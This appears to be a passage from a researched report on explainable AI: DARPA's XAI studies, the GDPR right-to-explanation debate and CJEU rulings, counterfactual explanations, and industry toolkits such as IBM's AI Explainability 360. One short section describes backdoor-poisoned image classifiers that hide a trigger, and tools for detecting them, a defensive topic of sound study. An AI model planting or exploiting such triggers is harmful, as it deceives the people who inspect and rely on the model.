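During two-hour sessions, participants predicted 14 of the agent's decisions and then wrote down how they thought it worked. Only the group that saw both heat maps and reward bars wrote significantly better accounts than the group that saw no explanations. Reward bars helped people predict the agent's next move more than heat maps did. However, every group's success varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group seemed to improve with practice.

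The researchers suspected that people couldn't form a coherent mental model of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of its own. It had learned which actions worked well without learning what would happen next. So they built an agent for a new game, based on StarCraft II, that predicts future states, searches a tree of possible moves, and shows part of that tree as its explanation. This should be more faithful than a typical post-hoc explanation because the agent uses the tree to choose its move, although the whole tree is too big for anyone to read.

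In a comparison with 22 students, the 11 who saw the tree made 48 remarks about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanation, while the 11 who saw only the agent's immediate options made 20. Most of the extra remarks just described what was on the display, perhaps because the tree display showed much more. But the students with the tree also reported more flaws in the agent's reasoning, nine compared with four.

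*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021) reports that the developers themselves used the tree to find important bugs, including faulty reasoning that was not apparent from the agent's final move. They also found that a tree can cover thousands of possible futures, and warned that flaws are hard to find without a procedure for searching it.

Oregon State then adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. In Oregon State's version, a person says what the agent should do next, watches what it does, reads the explanation, explains why the agent acted as it did, and suggests changes. Then the person draws conclusions about the agent as a whole.

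In the final experiment, two groups who knew strategy games but not AI received the same explanations, but only one group followed the review procedure. The agent's reasoning during the game had ten known flaws. People who used the procedure reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found a significantly larger share of the ten flaws, and a significantly larger share of their reports were correct.

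This is probably the strongest of the four teams' results, because the study had a proper comparison group and measured something a test operator would need to do. However, both groups had the same explanations, so it measured the effect of the procedure and not of the explanations. Dodge and colleagues concluded that explanation is better understood as a form of education than as an object that a system provides. That fits the psychology team's criticism of "spoon feeding", and it puts more of the burden on the people who organize the testing.

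### Carnegie Mellon: finding corrupted classifiers

Someone who can tamper with a classifier's training can make it behave normally except when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in an image. Researchers call such a classifier poisoned. Ordinary accuracy tests can easily miss this because few or no test images contain the trigger.

Carnegie Mellon's team built an interactive tool that helps people look for signs of a hidden trigger in a classifier and test suspected triggers. According to Turek, a person using the tool did better than the best automated detectors as of September 2020. The team also found that people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned classifier, because they don't need to know the exact trigger. Turek recommended that automated systems pick out suspicious classifiers and people make the final decision.

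All of this comes from the program's own summary, which doesn't give the number of people or the size of their advantage. The project also differed considerably from Carnegie Mellon's original plan to explain reinforcement learning. The user is an inspector who is deciding whether to accept a classifier and needs a faithful account of what it will do, so a plausible explanation of its normal behavior would be useless.

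### The program's 12,700 participants

Turek counted about 12,700 participants in the program's user studies. About 10,800 of them, or 85 percent, worked through an experiment on their own without active monitoring, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers guided the other 1,900, in person or by video call. Turek drew six conclusions:

- People prefer AI systems that explain their decisions to systems that only provide decisions.
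- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for them to help.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse.
- Measures can change over time.
- Letting users give advice raises trust significantly more than explanations alone.

These conclusions are plausible, but the briefing gives no effect sizes, and it is hard to tell from the large total how well any one of them is supported. The slide cites a May 2019 report on the first phase's evaluations, so some of the conclusions may rest on work from the program's first two years. The conclusion about advice repeats the finding of the Berkeley driving study, which had 20 participants.

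The preference for explanations is the least useful of the six, since people can prefer an explanation that misleads them. The claims about hard tasks and mental effort are more interesting because they suggest when explanations will backfire. On an easy task, a user has little to gain from an explanation and still has to read it. DARPA's analyst would presumably see both effects in one day, since she could classify some videos at a glance and would need help with others.

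If explanations do help most when the AI is wrong, that would be especially good news for appropriate trust, because those are the cases where overreliance does harm. The Rutgers results are a reason for caution, because the radiologists accepted the AI's mistakes in 39 percent of cases even when shown a heat map, mostly when they would have made the same mistakes on their own.

Most participants were still not the subject experts DARPA had in mind. Rutgers recruited specialists, but only eight. Supervised participants were not always experts either, since Oregon State's included university students who played strategy games.

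### The public toolkit

DARPA's planned software library became the XAI Toolkit (XAITK), a public website that collects code and papers from the program. The toolkit also includes a Python package for producing heat maps, so a developer can try several methods on the same classifier without rewriting the surrounding software.

Heat maps are easy to put in a toolkit because they need only a model and an image. Other results from the program are harder to package. Bayesian Teaching needs the training data and a simulated learner designed for the task, and Oregon State's agent had to learn to predict its game before anyone could display its reasoning. The after-action review is mostly a set of questions. Anyone can reuse them without installing software, but asking them takes time.

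## Does European data protection law give people a right to an explanation?

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation, at least when a computer alone makes an important decision that affects them. Legal scholars had argued for almost nine years about whether this right existed, and some computer scientists had cited it as a reason for their work long before the court confirmed it.

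### The text of the regulation

The dispute concerned a handful of provisions.

| Provision | Content | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22(1) | A right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects | Yes |
| Article 22(2) | Exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorizes it, or where the person explicitly consents | Yes |
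| Article 22(3) | Safeguards under the contract and consent exceptions, which include at least human intervention, a chance to express a view and a chance to contest the decision | Yes |
| Articles 13, 14 and 15 | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about their significance and likely consequences | Yes |
| Recital 71 | Similar safeguards, plus a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" | No |

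Articles 13 and 14 require an organization to provide this information when it collects someone's data or soon after it gets the data from somebody else. Article 15 lets people ask for it at any time. Courts use recitals, the numbered paragraphs in a law's preamble, to interpret the articles, but nobody can enforce a recital by itself.

Suppose the bank's network refuses a loan and no employee reviews the result. If the bank relies on consent or on the needs of the contract, the applicant can have a person review the case and can contest the refusal. It is much less clear that the applicant can find out why the network refused, because only the recital mentions an explanation. The matching list in Article 22(3) omits it.

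### Goodman and Flaxman announce the right

In June 2016, two months after the EU adopted the GDPR, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that the regulation would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision. They based this on the requirement for "meaningful information" in Articles 13 and 14 and did not mention the recital's reference to an explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the input features relate to the predictions, so that someone could work out whether a model is less likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority, and which features matter most.

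Goodman and Flaxman also thought explanations would help against discrimination. Article 22(4) restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data such as race. If the restriction covers only explicitly sensitive data, it achieves little, because an applicant's neighborhood can reveal their race. If it covers everything correlated with race, a bank may have to remove so much data that its model becomes useless. They concluded that people need to understand how a model comes to discriminate before they can fix it.

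The claim got attention because the GDPR allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater. Wired and other outlets reported it, and several public bodies, including a committee of the British House of Commons, repeated it. But Goodman and Flaxman had spent only a few sentences on the legal basis for the right and were mostly interested in what it would mean for machine learning.

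### The argument that no such right exists

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that people had been confusing two kinds of explanation. An explanation of system functionality is roughly a global one, covering, for example, which data a credit score uses and how lenders use the score. An explanation of a specific decision is a local one, and gives the weight of each fact in a particular applicant's score. A bank can describe its system before it makes a decision, but it can generally explain the decision only afterward.

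They then argued that the GDPR requires only the general kind:

- Recital 71 does describe an explanation of a specific decision, but it isn't binding.
- Article 22(3) is binding, but its list of safeguards does not include an explanation. An earlier draft did include one, so the omission was probably deliberate.
- The notices under Articles 13 and 14 come before the decision, so they can only describe the system.
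- A person can use Article 15 after a decision, but its wording is the same as in Articles 13 and 14, so it should require the same information.

"Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the ...", published in 2017, argued that the regulation gave people only a limited "right to be informed". Even this right would apply only to decisions with no human involvement, and a company might avoid it by having an employee approve each result. It was also unclear whether Article 22 prohibited automated decisions or merely let people object to them.

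The point about the earlier draft is strong evidence of what the legislators intended. The argument from identical wording is weaker, because the same words can require more once there is a decision to explain.

### Replies, and a doubt about the remedy

Selbst and Powles argued in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR do give people a right to an explanation. They thought Goodman and Flaxman had asserted the right without defending it, and that Wachter and colleagues had overreacted. The articles require "meaningful information", and Selbst and Powles wrote, "This is a right to explanation, whether one uses the phrase or not." The information has to be meaningful to the person concerned, who is presumably not a technical expert. Their test was whether it lets that person do something, such as contest the decision or judge whether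 they have a discrimination claim. A general description of the decision-making system would often fail this test.

They did not want the law to prescribe a method, since a rule that every explanation must list the main factors might exclude useful models that people could explain in other ways. But they accepted that companies could not lawfully use a technology that could not meet the legal requirement at all.

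Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé reached a similar conclusion the same year, arguing for a right to "legibility" that would cover both an algorithm's design and its use in practice. They also argued that Article 22 should still apply when a human merely signs off on an automated decision.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that the right would do much good even if it existed. In their 2017 paper, *Slave to the Algorithm?*, they wrote that it was probably not the remedy people were looking for. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they argued that individual rights in privacy law have tended to put too much of the burden on ordinary people. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which an explanation gives only the illusion of a remedy. An applicant who receives a perfect explanation still has to spot what is wrong with the decision, complain, and perhaps go to court. They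 wanted more attention to measures such as impact assessments and to agencies that act on users' behalf.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt then worked with the computer scientist Chris Russell on a kind of explanation that companies could give whatever the law required. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) starts from the idea that a refused person might want to understand the decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. None of these requires an account of the model's inner workings. The paper proposes a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the outcome. For example, a refused loan applicant who earns £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

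To find the change, a computer solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the real application, $x'$ is an altered one, $f$ is the model and $y'$ is the output the applicant needs. The first term is large if the altered application misses the target, and $d$ is large if the two applications differ a lot. $\lambda$ sets how much reaching the target counts relative to staying close to the real application. In practice the computer solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. The search resembles training, except that it changes the application instead of the model's weights.

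For the distance, they suggested

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical person's value for feature $k$ lies from the median. Dividing by it gives less weight to changes in features that vary widely. Summing absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, which are easier to put in a letter.

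Suppose a simplified model estimates the chance of default as 0.30, plus 0.01 for every $1,000 of debt, minus 0.005 for every $1,000 of income. An applicant with debts of $50,000 and an income of $40,000 gets 0.30 + 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.60, and the bank lends only at 0.50 or below. The applicant could reach 0.50 by owing $10,000 less or by earning $20,000 more. If the MAD is $5,000 for debts and $15,000 for income, the debt change has a distance of 2 and the income change has a distance of about 1.33, so the search picks the income change because it is smaller by this measure.

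| $\lambda$ | Income in the altered application | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $40,000 | 0.600 |
| 100 | $46,700 | 0.567 |
| 1,000 | $58,700 | 0.507 |
| 10,000 | $59,900 | 0.501 |

The letter would tell the applicant that an income of $60,000 would have been enough. Unlike a LIME explanation, this statement does not depend on a surrogate model, and the bank can check it by running the altered application through its actual model. The statement also reveals little about the formula, which matters to companies that want to protect trade secrets.

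The answer depends on how distance is measured, however. In plain dollars, the smaller change is to owe $10,000 less. Squaring the scaled differences before adding them gives a mixture of about $3,100 less debt and $13,800 more income. The applicant may find it far easier to pay off debts than to earn 50% more, so Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals.

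Their own experiments, in which they trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, showed other problems. A badly chosen distance measure led to impossible suggestions, such as an earlier grade average of −1.6. With a better measure, the counterfactuals for two Black students raised their exam scores and changed their race to white to bring their predicted grades up to the average, which was evidence that the network used race. But the counterfactuals for the three white students, from the same network, mentioned only the exam, so an explanation that doesn't mention race doesn't show that race played no part.

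The method also treats features as independent, but an applicant who changes employers to earn more will have fewer years in the same job, which may count against them. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out cause and effect because accurate causal models are hard to build. The bank may also retrain its model before the applicant reapplies, so the earlier answer may no longer hold unless the bank promises to honor it. For photographs, the nearest input that changes the result often differs too little for a person to see, so it doesn't explain the result.

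### What the Court of Justice decided

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

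This left a gap, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender generally could not explain a score it had not calculated. On December 7, 2023, the CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. It left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

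The Court did not settle the dispute over explanations until February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet owed her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by a second court wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of other scores so that CK could check the result.

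The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the decision-making mechanism works and its result in their case. These are the two kinds of explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had distinguished. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand, which is close to the test that Selbst and Powles had proposed. It also used Recital 71, which is not directly enforceable, to interpret the binding article.

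The judgment also requires the company to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending a complex formula or describing every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must meet this duty even if its system is complex. The national court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term.

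The words "actually applied" seem to require an explanation that is faithful to the model, so a company that relies on a loose approximation might not comply. The Court did not discuss particular methods, so this remains an inference. CK also did not gain a general right to the formula, which would let her check an explanation herself. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austria's did.

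### A second right in the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions that count as fully automated. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also applies when a person decides on the basis of an AI system's output, so a bank could not avoid the duty to explain by having a loan officer sign each refusal. The article covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing loan applications (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

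It is less clear when the right takes effect. The EU AI Act originally set the date as August 2, 2026. A law that delays parts of the Act entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*. The rules for high-risk systems of this kind now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

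The European Commission's proposal for the delay, reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), covered only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the final law kept that wording, Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026. However, the delayed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

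### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR. One would have made clear that a company can rely on the contract exception in Article 22 to automate a decision even if a human could have made it. This change did not address what companies must explain.

The change may not survive. *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped it. The governments were still reworking the text in June 2026, when Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that they were trimming the articles and expanding the recitals. Moving material into the recitals looks less harmless after the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment than it might have in 2016.

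### The law as a reason for research

Goodman and Flaxman addressed computer scientists, presenting the law as an opportunity to design algorithms that people could understand, and took their paper to a 2016 machine-learning workshop on interpretability. Counterfactual explanations came directly out of the legal debate, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued that the method met and exceeded what the GDPR required. Later work continued to link law and computer science. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), for example, includes a table that matches EU provisions with the people each kind of explanation serves.

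DARPA's program originated separately from the GDPR. It was in preparation before the EU adopted the law, and the research description in DARPA's 2016 announcement does not mention it. A counterfactual explanation can give a refused applicant grounds to contest one decision, but it would be much less help to DARPA's analyst in judging when to rely on the software.

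## What did the companies' explanation toolkits do, and who used them?

While DARPA's teams ran their experiments, large technology companies turned explanation methods into ready-made software. Google released the What-If Tool in 2018. Microsoft's InterpretML, IBM's AI Explainability 360 and Facebook's Captum followed in 2019, all free and open source. Google and Amazon also added explanations to the machine-learning services they sell in the cloud. Most of the methods had already appeared in research papers, so the companies mainly made them easier to use.

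| Toolkit | Main methods | Intended users | Reason the makers gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-If Tool (Google) | Editing inputs, counterfactuals, fairness measures | Students, data scientists, product managers | Testing a model on many inputs and groups of people with little code |
| InterpretML (Microsoft) | Interpretable models, LIME, SHAP | Practitioners and researchers | Debugging, regulatory compliance, high-risk uses such as health care |
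| AI Explainability 360 (IBM) | Rule-based models, similar past cases, contrastive explanations | Data scientists, on behalf of many audiences | Different people need different explanations |
| Captum (Facebook) | Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, versions of SHAP | Developers who use PyTorch, a software framework for neural networks | Other toolkits supported PyTorch poorly |
| SageMaker Clarify (Amazon) | KernelSHAP, measures of bias | Cloud customers without special expertise | Regulation, business needs, debugging |

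### What each toolkit did

The What-If Tool shows each record in a dataset as a dot. A user can pick one, change a value and run the model again. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues demonstrated this in *The What-If Tool* (2019) on census data, with a network that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Changing one person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 raised the network's score from 0.336 to 0.991.

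The tool also finds the most similar person in the dataset who got the opposite prediction. This person is always a real record, whereas Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals could describe impossible people. Here, the closest match had capital gains of zero, which seemed to contradict the first result. A plot of the score against capital gains showed why. The network had learned that small gains indicate a low income and large ones a high income, but that zero indicates neither. A user who had tried only the one edit would have misunderstood how capital gains affected the prediction.

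Google's team had hoped that journalists, activists and civil society groups would use the tool. In testing, the team found that people who already had a trained model and a dataset tended to be more technical, so it aimed the tool instead at people with some machine-learning experience.

InterpretML lets users run interpretable models and post-hoc methods with the same commands, so that they can compare the two. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) also introduced the explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature.

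Captum is closer to a workshop for neural network specialists. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, warned that visual explanations can mislead, and included two automatic tests of feature attributions. One of them, infidelity, checks whether the scores predict what happens when the input changes:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{T}\Phi - (F(x) - F(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

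$F$ is the network, $x$ is the input, $\Phi$ is the list of scores and $I$ is a random change to the input. For example, a network that multiplies two pixel values has the plain gradient (3, 2) at the input (2, 3). If the gradient is used as the scores, the predicted drop for a change of (0.1, 0) is 0.3, which is correct. For a change of (1, 1), the predicted drop is 5, but the output falls from 6 to 2, a drop of 4, so the squared error is 1. The result therefore depends on how large a change the user chooses to test.

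Amazon launched Clarify in December 2020 as part of SageMaker, its service for building and running models. Customers had told the company that they were writing custom code to join open-source packages, then collecting screenshots by hand for compliance teams and auditors. According to *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the team chose KernelSHAP because it needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model, although faster versions of SHAP exist for particular types of model. Clarify also monitors models in use and sends an alert if the ranking of important features changes too much.

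Google Cloud began selling a similar service in November 2019, with integrated gradients and a sampling version of Shapley values.

### One refused applicant in IBM's toolkit

IBM's team built its toolkit on the idea that a loan officer, a refused applicant and a bank executive need different explanations. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) includes a decision tree of questions for choosing among the toolkit's methods. For a loan officer, the tree leads to ProtoDash, which explains a decision by showing similar past cases.

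The credit tutorial for AI Explainability 360 applies ProtoDash to a dataset of 10,459 applications for credit secured on a home. Applicant 1272 goes through these steps:

1. The software takes 23 facts from the applicant's credit report and rescales them to a common range.
2. A small neural network, which is right about 72 percent of the time on new applicants, produces a score of 0.41 for "Bad" and −0.39 for "Good". "Bad" is higher, so the bank would refuse. The screen calls these numbers "prediction probabilities", which they can't be, since one is negative.
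3. ProtoDash searches the training data for applicants whom the network also labeled "Bad". It picks five who together represent this applicant well, and gives each a weight.
4. The loan officer sees the five side by side, with a score from 0 to 1 for how closely each one matches the applicant on each fact.

The first match gets 78 percent of the total weight.

| | Applicant 1272 | Closest match |
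|---|---|---|
| Overall risk rating (higher is better) | 65 | 73 |
| Accounts in good standing | 17 | 19 |
| Share of accounts never late | 100% | 100% |
| Card balances as a share of the limit | 57% | 31% |
| Credit inquiries in the last six months | 5 | 0 |

Applicant 1272 and the match have identical values for seven of the 23 facts. Six record a clean payment history, and the seventh is that neither opened an account in the past year. These facts should have helped the applicant, so the resemblance does little to explain the refusal to the loan officer. The match also has lower card balances and fewer inquiries, the two facts in the table that look worst for applicant 1272.

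The similarity scores have a problem too. The formula for a fact is

$$\theta_j = \exp\left(-\frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the applicant's value, $x'_j$ is the match's value and $\sigma_j$ is how widely the values vary. The tutorial calculates $\sigma_j$ from just the five matches. One of them has a risk rating of 0, probably because the data cleaning turned a missing value into a zero, and this makes the ratings seem to vary a great deal. The closest match therefore scores 0.73 for its rating. With the other four matches alone, the same formula gives 0.29.

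A loan officer could also misread the row labeled "RiskPerformance", which is "Bad" for all five. The dataset uses that name for whether people actually repaid, but the tutorial's code fills the row with the network's predictions. An officer who concluded that five similar people had defaulted would be using the network's predictions as evidence that the network is right.

For the applicant, the toolkit has a contrastive method that looks for the smallest additions to the credit record that would have changed the decision. For the bank's data scientists, the tutorial trains a model with only two rules that is right 69.7 percent of the time. That model would also refuse applicant 1272, who has a risk rating of 75 or lower and 17 or fewer accounts in good standing.

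### Lending law and cloud sales

American lenders had to explain credit refusals long before neural networks became a concern. Fortune's *Did Artificial Intelligence Deny You Credit?* (2017) reported that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to an explanation, and that AI was making this harder to provide. The regulation under the Act requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons, so they can't just tell applicants that their score was too low.

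Feature attributions looked like a natural way to fill in these letters. Wang, Lesner and colleagues at the software company Intuit found in *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring* that a gradient boosting model beat a traditional scorecard by 7 percent on a measure of how well scores separate good borrowers from bad ones. They couldn't use it for loans unless they could give understandable and specific reasons for its results, so they developed an explanation technique based partly on SHAP. Researchers at the credit bureau Equifax wrote in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) that US lenders use explanations to give reasons for refusals, alert people to problems in their credit files and check for unfair lending, and that European requirements were stricter.

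Banks' need to explain their models made machine learning harder to sell to them. *Show your workings*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reported that trouble explaining models to regulators and senior managers was holding back machine learning in most banks' core lending business. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reported that a group from a major financial regulator had also asked IBM for help deciding how to update the regulator's rules, and that banks often left more accurate models unused because of the existing rules on explanations.

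IBM built its free toolkit into Cloud Pak for Data, one of its commercial products, and based a paid explanation library on it. Amazon charges for the computing, but not much. Explaining 1,000 predictions on one machine cost $0.13, and explaining 100,000 cost $6.43. Amazon probably gained more from making regulated customers comfortable running their models on its service than from these fees. Google and Facebook had a less direct interest, since the What-If Tool and Captum made their machine-learning frameworks more useful.

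None of this solved the problem of accuracy. A lender that uses SHAP to choose its principal reasons for refusing an applicant could get different reasons by running SHAP again on the same application. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) still treated the reliability of such explanations as a key policy issue, along with whether refusal notices should show applicants a plausible path to approval.

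### NIST's four principles

The US government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its own account in September 2021. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues proposed that an explainable system should meet these conditions:

- **Explanation:** it provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
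- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

NIST's principles are voluntary and set no minimum accuracy for explanations. But they do include faithfulness as a separate requirement, while DARPA had left it out of its list of measures. IBM's and Facebook's toolkits included automatic tests of faithfulness, though users had to choose to run them.

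The toolkits did much less about knowledge limits. LIME and SHAP produce scores even for an applicant unlike anyone in the training data, and the scores don't show the loan officer that the model has little basis for its prediction.

### Who asked for the explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), by Umang Bhatt and colleagues, is based on interviews about how organizations used explanations. The company Fiddler Labs first led about twenty interviews with data scientists who were not yet using explanation tools. The main study then covered roughly thirty people at about twenty organizations, a third of them from universities, think tanks and other non-profits. Most of the explanations in use were for machine-learning engineers debugging their own models, and the people affected by a model's decisions seldom saw them.

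The sample is small and not random, but the companies' own examples fit the same pattern. Two of the three case studies of the What-If Tool describe debugging. One researcher noticed that changing a certain feature never changed a model's predictions, and traced this to a bug that kept the feature from reaching the model. A software engineer compared two versions of a medical model and discovered that faulty code had swapped patients' first and last measurements. Ordinary accuracy tests had missed the bug because the test data had the same error.

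Amazon's main customer example was Zopa, a British lender. Its data scientists used Clarify to check a fraud model, and they told its own underwriters which features contributed most to a high fraud score. In Clarify's first few months, 64 percent of jobs calculated feature importance and the rest measured bias. But 54 percent of the explanation jobs came from Autopilot, an Amazon product that builds models automatically, so those jobs don't show that anyone wanted an explanation or read it.

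IBM reported wider uses, including one at a chip manufacturer. IBM's researchers transferred information from a neural network to a decision tree, which raised the tree's performance by about 13 percent. Engineers then tightened control of some of the factors the tree identified, and the number of silicon wafers within specification rose by 1.3 percent. This is a real use by subject experts, but the account comes from the toolkit's makers, and the explanations came from the decision tree. The toolkit had 26,218 downloads in its first two years, while the *shap* package gets millions a month.

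*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a one-day workshop in which academics, lawyers, policymakers and people from industry tried to work out what explanations for people outside a company would require. The paper notes that little earlier work had brought these groups together.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Engineers were the main audience for the toolkits. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists understood what they saw when using InterpretML's interpretable models and the *shap* package. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about the problems they run into, then planted those problems in census data and watched 11 data scientists explore a model trained on it. For instance, the researchers replaced the ages of 10 percent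 of the high earners with the average age, 38, which made the predicted income spike at 38.

Participants noticed only about 2.5 of the six problems on average. Ten of the 11 questioned whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work, but only four caught the false ages. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular, and one reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

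The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw normal charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names shuffled so that the least important features appeared most important. The shuffled charts made people less confident in the model, but no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to voice suspicion about it. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as more ready than not.

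People using InterpretML's models read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than people using SHAP. Three of the researchers had helped create InterpretML, and the two tools explained different models, so this comparison is less convincing than the finding about overtrust, which applied to both tools.

### The questions users might ask

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) turned the kinds of explanation that algorithms can produce into a list of questions a user might ask. They used the list to interview 20 designers who worked on AI products, and extended it using the designers' answers. LIME or a counterfactual can help answer some of the questions, such as why the system made a prediction or what would have to change to get another one, but a feature attribution can't show what data the system learned from or how often it makes mistakes.

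The designers were speaking for their users, so this is indirect evidence of what users want. A follow-up paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), recommended that product teams start from users' questions and then choose the explanation method. The team tried the process on a system that predicts adverse events in health care.

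### Which toolkits lasted

Captum and InterpretML both had new releases in 2025, so their developers were probably still maintaining them in 2026. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes how Captum's developers adapted it to newer kinds of model. The other two free toolkits look dormant. The What-If Tool's Python package seems to have had no new version since 2021, and AI Explainability 360's seems to have had none since 2023.

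Researchers still use the What-If Tool as a point of comparison. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) describes it as flexible but notes that integrating it takes programming skills.

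## How did explainable AI spread beyond DARPA?

By the end of 2019, researchers with no connection to DARPA's program were using its name, "explainable AI" or XAI, for the whole subject. Company toolkits still used different terms, with IBM putting "Explainability" in its toolkit's name and Microsoft naming InterpretML after the rival label, "interpretable machine learning". "Explainable AI" became the more common heading for surveys and grants, and later for a conference. Much of the research under that heading was older than the program.

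### How many papers are there?

Studies that count publications on explainable AI show that the field grew very quickly, but their totals differ by more than a factor of ten. Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, analyzed 1,521 documents and cited two larger counts, by Sharma and colleagues and by Celepkolu and colleagues. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a professional librarian and found 18,254.

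| Who counted | What the count includes | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinivasa and colleagues | Records from the OpenAlex database for 2016 to 2025 that mention explainable AI, XAI, explainability or interpretable machine learning, after cleaning | 1,521 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Records from the Scopus database | 4,781 |
| Jacovi | Papers up to December 2022 that match at least two of 20 keywords, plus papers from curated lists and citations | 5,199 |
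| Celepkolu and colleagues | Records from the Web of Science database | 13,961 |
| Suh and colleagues | Papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability | 18,254 |

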